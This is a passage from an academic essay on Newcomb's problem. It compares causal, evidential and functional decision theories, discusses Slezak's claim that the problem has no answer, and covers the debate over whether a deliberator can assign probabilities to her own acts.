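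But the halting problem only rules out a method that works for every program. A predictor can predict one program that does finish by running it. If the program is also running the predictor, however, each calculation has to contain the whole of the other, so neither finishes and the decider never chooses a box. Another participant thought that a player who could predict Omega as well as Omega predicts her would reduce Newcomb's problem to absurdity. It seems more accurate to say the problem assumes she can't. A predictor that reads a gene or looks up a birthplace always finishes, but its method may be simple enough for her to work out what it predicts and do the opposite.

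Making both boxes transparent has the same effect as announcing the prediction, since she can see whether the million is there. Each of the four characters that Viger and colleagues considered then leaves the predictor in a different position:

| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | Predictions that would come true |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | Takes one box | Only "one box" |
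| Takes both | Takes both | Only "both boxes" |
| Takes one box | Takes both | Either |
| Takes both | Takes one box | Neither |

The predictor can't be wrong about the person in the third row, because its prediction causes her to do what it predicted. This makes it more like Talbott's interfering predictor than like one that finds out what she is going to do. The prediction also causes the choice of the person in the last row, but she always does the opposite of what was predicted. So whether a predictor is reliable with transparent boxes depends partly on the players' characters.

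When the boxes are transparent, CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, and FDT recommends taking only one. Followers of FDT usually find the million, while followers of the other two theories usually find only the $1,000. If getting rich is the test, evidentialists fail it here along with causalists. Schwarz argues in *Why ain'cha rich?* that such comparisons are uninformative unless the people compared face the same choice. If he offered a five-star menu to guests who had endorsed CDT, and a choice of rotten rat meat or stale bread to guests who had endorsed EDT, nobody would treat the quality of their dinners as evidence about decision theory.

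The dispute is then about which choices count as the same:

- Ahmed groups people by what they know when they choose, which favours one-boxing when the box is opaque.
- Schwarz groups them by everything relevant that they can't control, including what is in the box, which favours two-boxing.
- FDT's defenders group together people who see the million and people who don't.

Schwarz admits he has no argument for his grouping that would persuade someone who doesn't already share his view, and he thinks the others have none either.

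He also reports a case of Frank Arntzenius's in which evidentialists end up poorer than causalists. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. If you hear that it will, you expect $2 from betting on the Red Sox and $1 from betting on the Yankees. If you hear that it won't, you expect to lose $1 on the Red Sox or $2 on the Yankees. So if you follow EDT, you always bet on the Red Sox, and you lose $0.70 on average. Always betting on the Yankees, which Schwarz says CDT recommends, gains $0.70 on average.

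Given what Schwarz says about Paul, this account of CDT may be too simple. If a woman hears that she will lose her bet and notices that she is leaning towards the Yankees, she has reason to think that the Yankees will lose and that she should switch to the Red Sox. Once she leans towards the Red Sox, she has reason to switch back.

### Slezak's argument that there is no right answer

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, argues that the ordinary Newcomb problem contains a hidden defier, and that it therefore has no right answer. His argument goes like this:

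1. I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
2. The demon predicts whatever I choose.
3. So I choose the opposite of whatever I choose.

This resembles the liar paradox, in which the sentence "This sentence is false" is true if it is false and false if it is true. Slezak thinks the demon only reflects the chooser's decision back to her, so she is playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against herself. He compares his view with Jeffrey's final view. In 2004 Jeffrey stopped regarding Newcomb's problem as a real decision problem and likened it to Escher's picture of a staircase that climbs in a loop back to its start.

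The argument fails at its first step, because Newcomb's problem does not require the chooser to do the opposite of what the demon predicts. Someone who takes both boxes when the demon expected her to does what it predicted, and so does a one-boxer who finds the million. Both combinations are consistent, so in this respect the problem is more like "This sentence is true", which one can call true or false without contradiction, than like the liar sentence. The Psychopath Button and Death in Damascus are closer to what Slezak describes, because each decision in them gives the chooser a reason to reverse it. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is ratifiable, so a causal theorist who decides on it has no reason to change her mind.

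Slezak has a separate argument against treating the choice and the prediction as effects of a common cause. On that account, the predictor reads a brain state that exists before the decision, and Slezak thinks this leaves a gap in which the chooser could change her mind. He argues that a reliable predictor would have foreseen the change, so the only brain state that matters is the one at the moment of decision, and that state can't have caused an earlier prediction. He concludes that the link between choice and prediction is mysterious, and that looking for a plausible mechanism misses the point of the story.

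But a predictor can foresee a change of mind from the earlier conditions that will produce it, just as an astronomer predicts an eclipse from where the moon is now. The time between prediction and choice matters only if something unforeseeable happens in it, and Slezak's own demon allows for that, since it is wrong 5% of the time. Neal's category predictor works from statistics about other people rather than by reflecting the chooser's thoughts, and its success isn't mysterious. Lu's view that a predictor's powers need explaining seems more useful than Slezak's ban on explanations, because much of the advice in these cases depends on how the predictor works.

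### Whether a chooser can predict her own act

Slezak's conclusion has some support from philosophers who think that a person can't treat her own choice as something to predict while she is making it. Wolfgang Spohn defended this view in 1977, long before he argued for one-boxing, and Isaac Levi summed it up in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. Levi thought that Newcomb's problem and both theories that address it mistakenly allow the chooser to assign probabilities to her own acts.

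One argument for the view starts from a common way to measure someone's probability for an event, which is to find the odds at which she would bet on either side of it. If the event is her taking both boxes, she can bet heavily on it at any odds and then take both boxes to collect. James Joyce replies that this shows only that bets are a bad way to measure this kind of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a bet to a thermometer, which can change the temperature of the liquid it measures.

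Another argument against assigning probabilities to your own acts is that it would be absurd to decide what to do by considering how likely you are to do it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes the reply that this would be absurd, but that you can still have such probabilities as long as you don't use them to work out what the acts are worth. The reply works for EDT, where Paul's value for pressing is −90 however likely he is to press, but it works less well for CDT. CDT's formula doesn't include the probability that Paul presses, but it does include the probability that he is a psychopath, which depends on how likely he is to press. At the start, Paul's reasoning under CDT is much like thinking "I'm unlikely to press, so I should."

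Wlodek Rabinowicz challenged the thesis in 2002, and Levi defended it against him in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects several arguments for the thesis, including those based on agency and betting. He adds that if people had no probabilities for their own acts, such gaps would be everywhere, since people deliberate all the time. Vavova reports that Hájek considers the thesis bankrupt.

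Joyce holds that a deliberator who regards herself as free needn't match her beliefs about her own acts to the evidence she had beforehand, because deciding gives her new evidence. Liu and Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* that this view amounts to the thesis Joyce rejects, and that the two sides disagree largely about what to call a prediction, an intention or a belief.

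If Levi is right, it is less clear how a choice can be evidence of the chooser's category. Let G be membership of the category and A be the act. The probabilities have to satisfy

P(G) = P(G | A) × P(A) + P(G | not A) × (1 − P(A))

If A is evidence about G, then P(G | A) and P(G | not-A) differ, and these two probabilities together with P(G) determine P(A). For example, if a predictor is right 90% of the time and you think it 30% likely that the million is there, you must think it 25% likely that you will take one box. So a chooser who assigns no probability to her act must also give up at least one of the other three probabilities.

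She could give up the probability of G and keep the conditional probabilities. She might have no view about whether she will take one box or both, but still know that 90% of one-boxers find the million. She couldn't then calculate P(G | A) by dividing by P(A), but she could take it directly from the predictor's record. Her choice would still be evidence of her category, and EDT would still recommend one box. CDT would still recommend both, since it doesn't need the probability of the million. But CDT couldn't recommend anything to Paul, who can't work out the value of pressing the button without a probability that he is a psychopath.

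If she gave up the conditional probabilities instead, she would no longer treat her choice as evidence about her category while deliberating, so EDT would have no evidential link between the two to use. Other people could still treat the choice as evidence, and so could she once she had chosen.

In the Coin Flip Creation problem, it looks strange for the chooser either to set aside what she knows about herself or to let her decision outweigh it. She knows that the coin was fair and that the people Omega creates take one box if it lands heads and both if it lands tails, so she seems to know that she had an even chance of being a one-boxer. Levi would have her set this aside while she deliberates. Joyce's view lets her keep it as background and let her own decision outweigh it. Once she decides on one box and is sure she will take it, she can also be sure that the coin landed heads and that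 the million is there. A causal theorist at this point would still expect to get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. As she changed her mind, she would become sure that the coin had landed tails and that the opaque box was empty.
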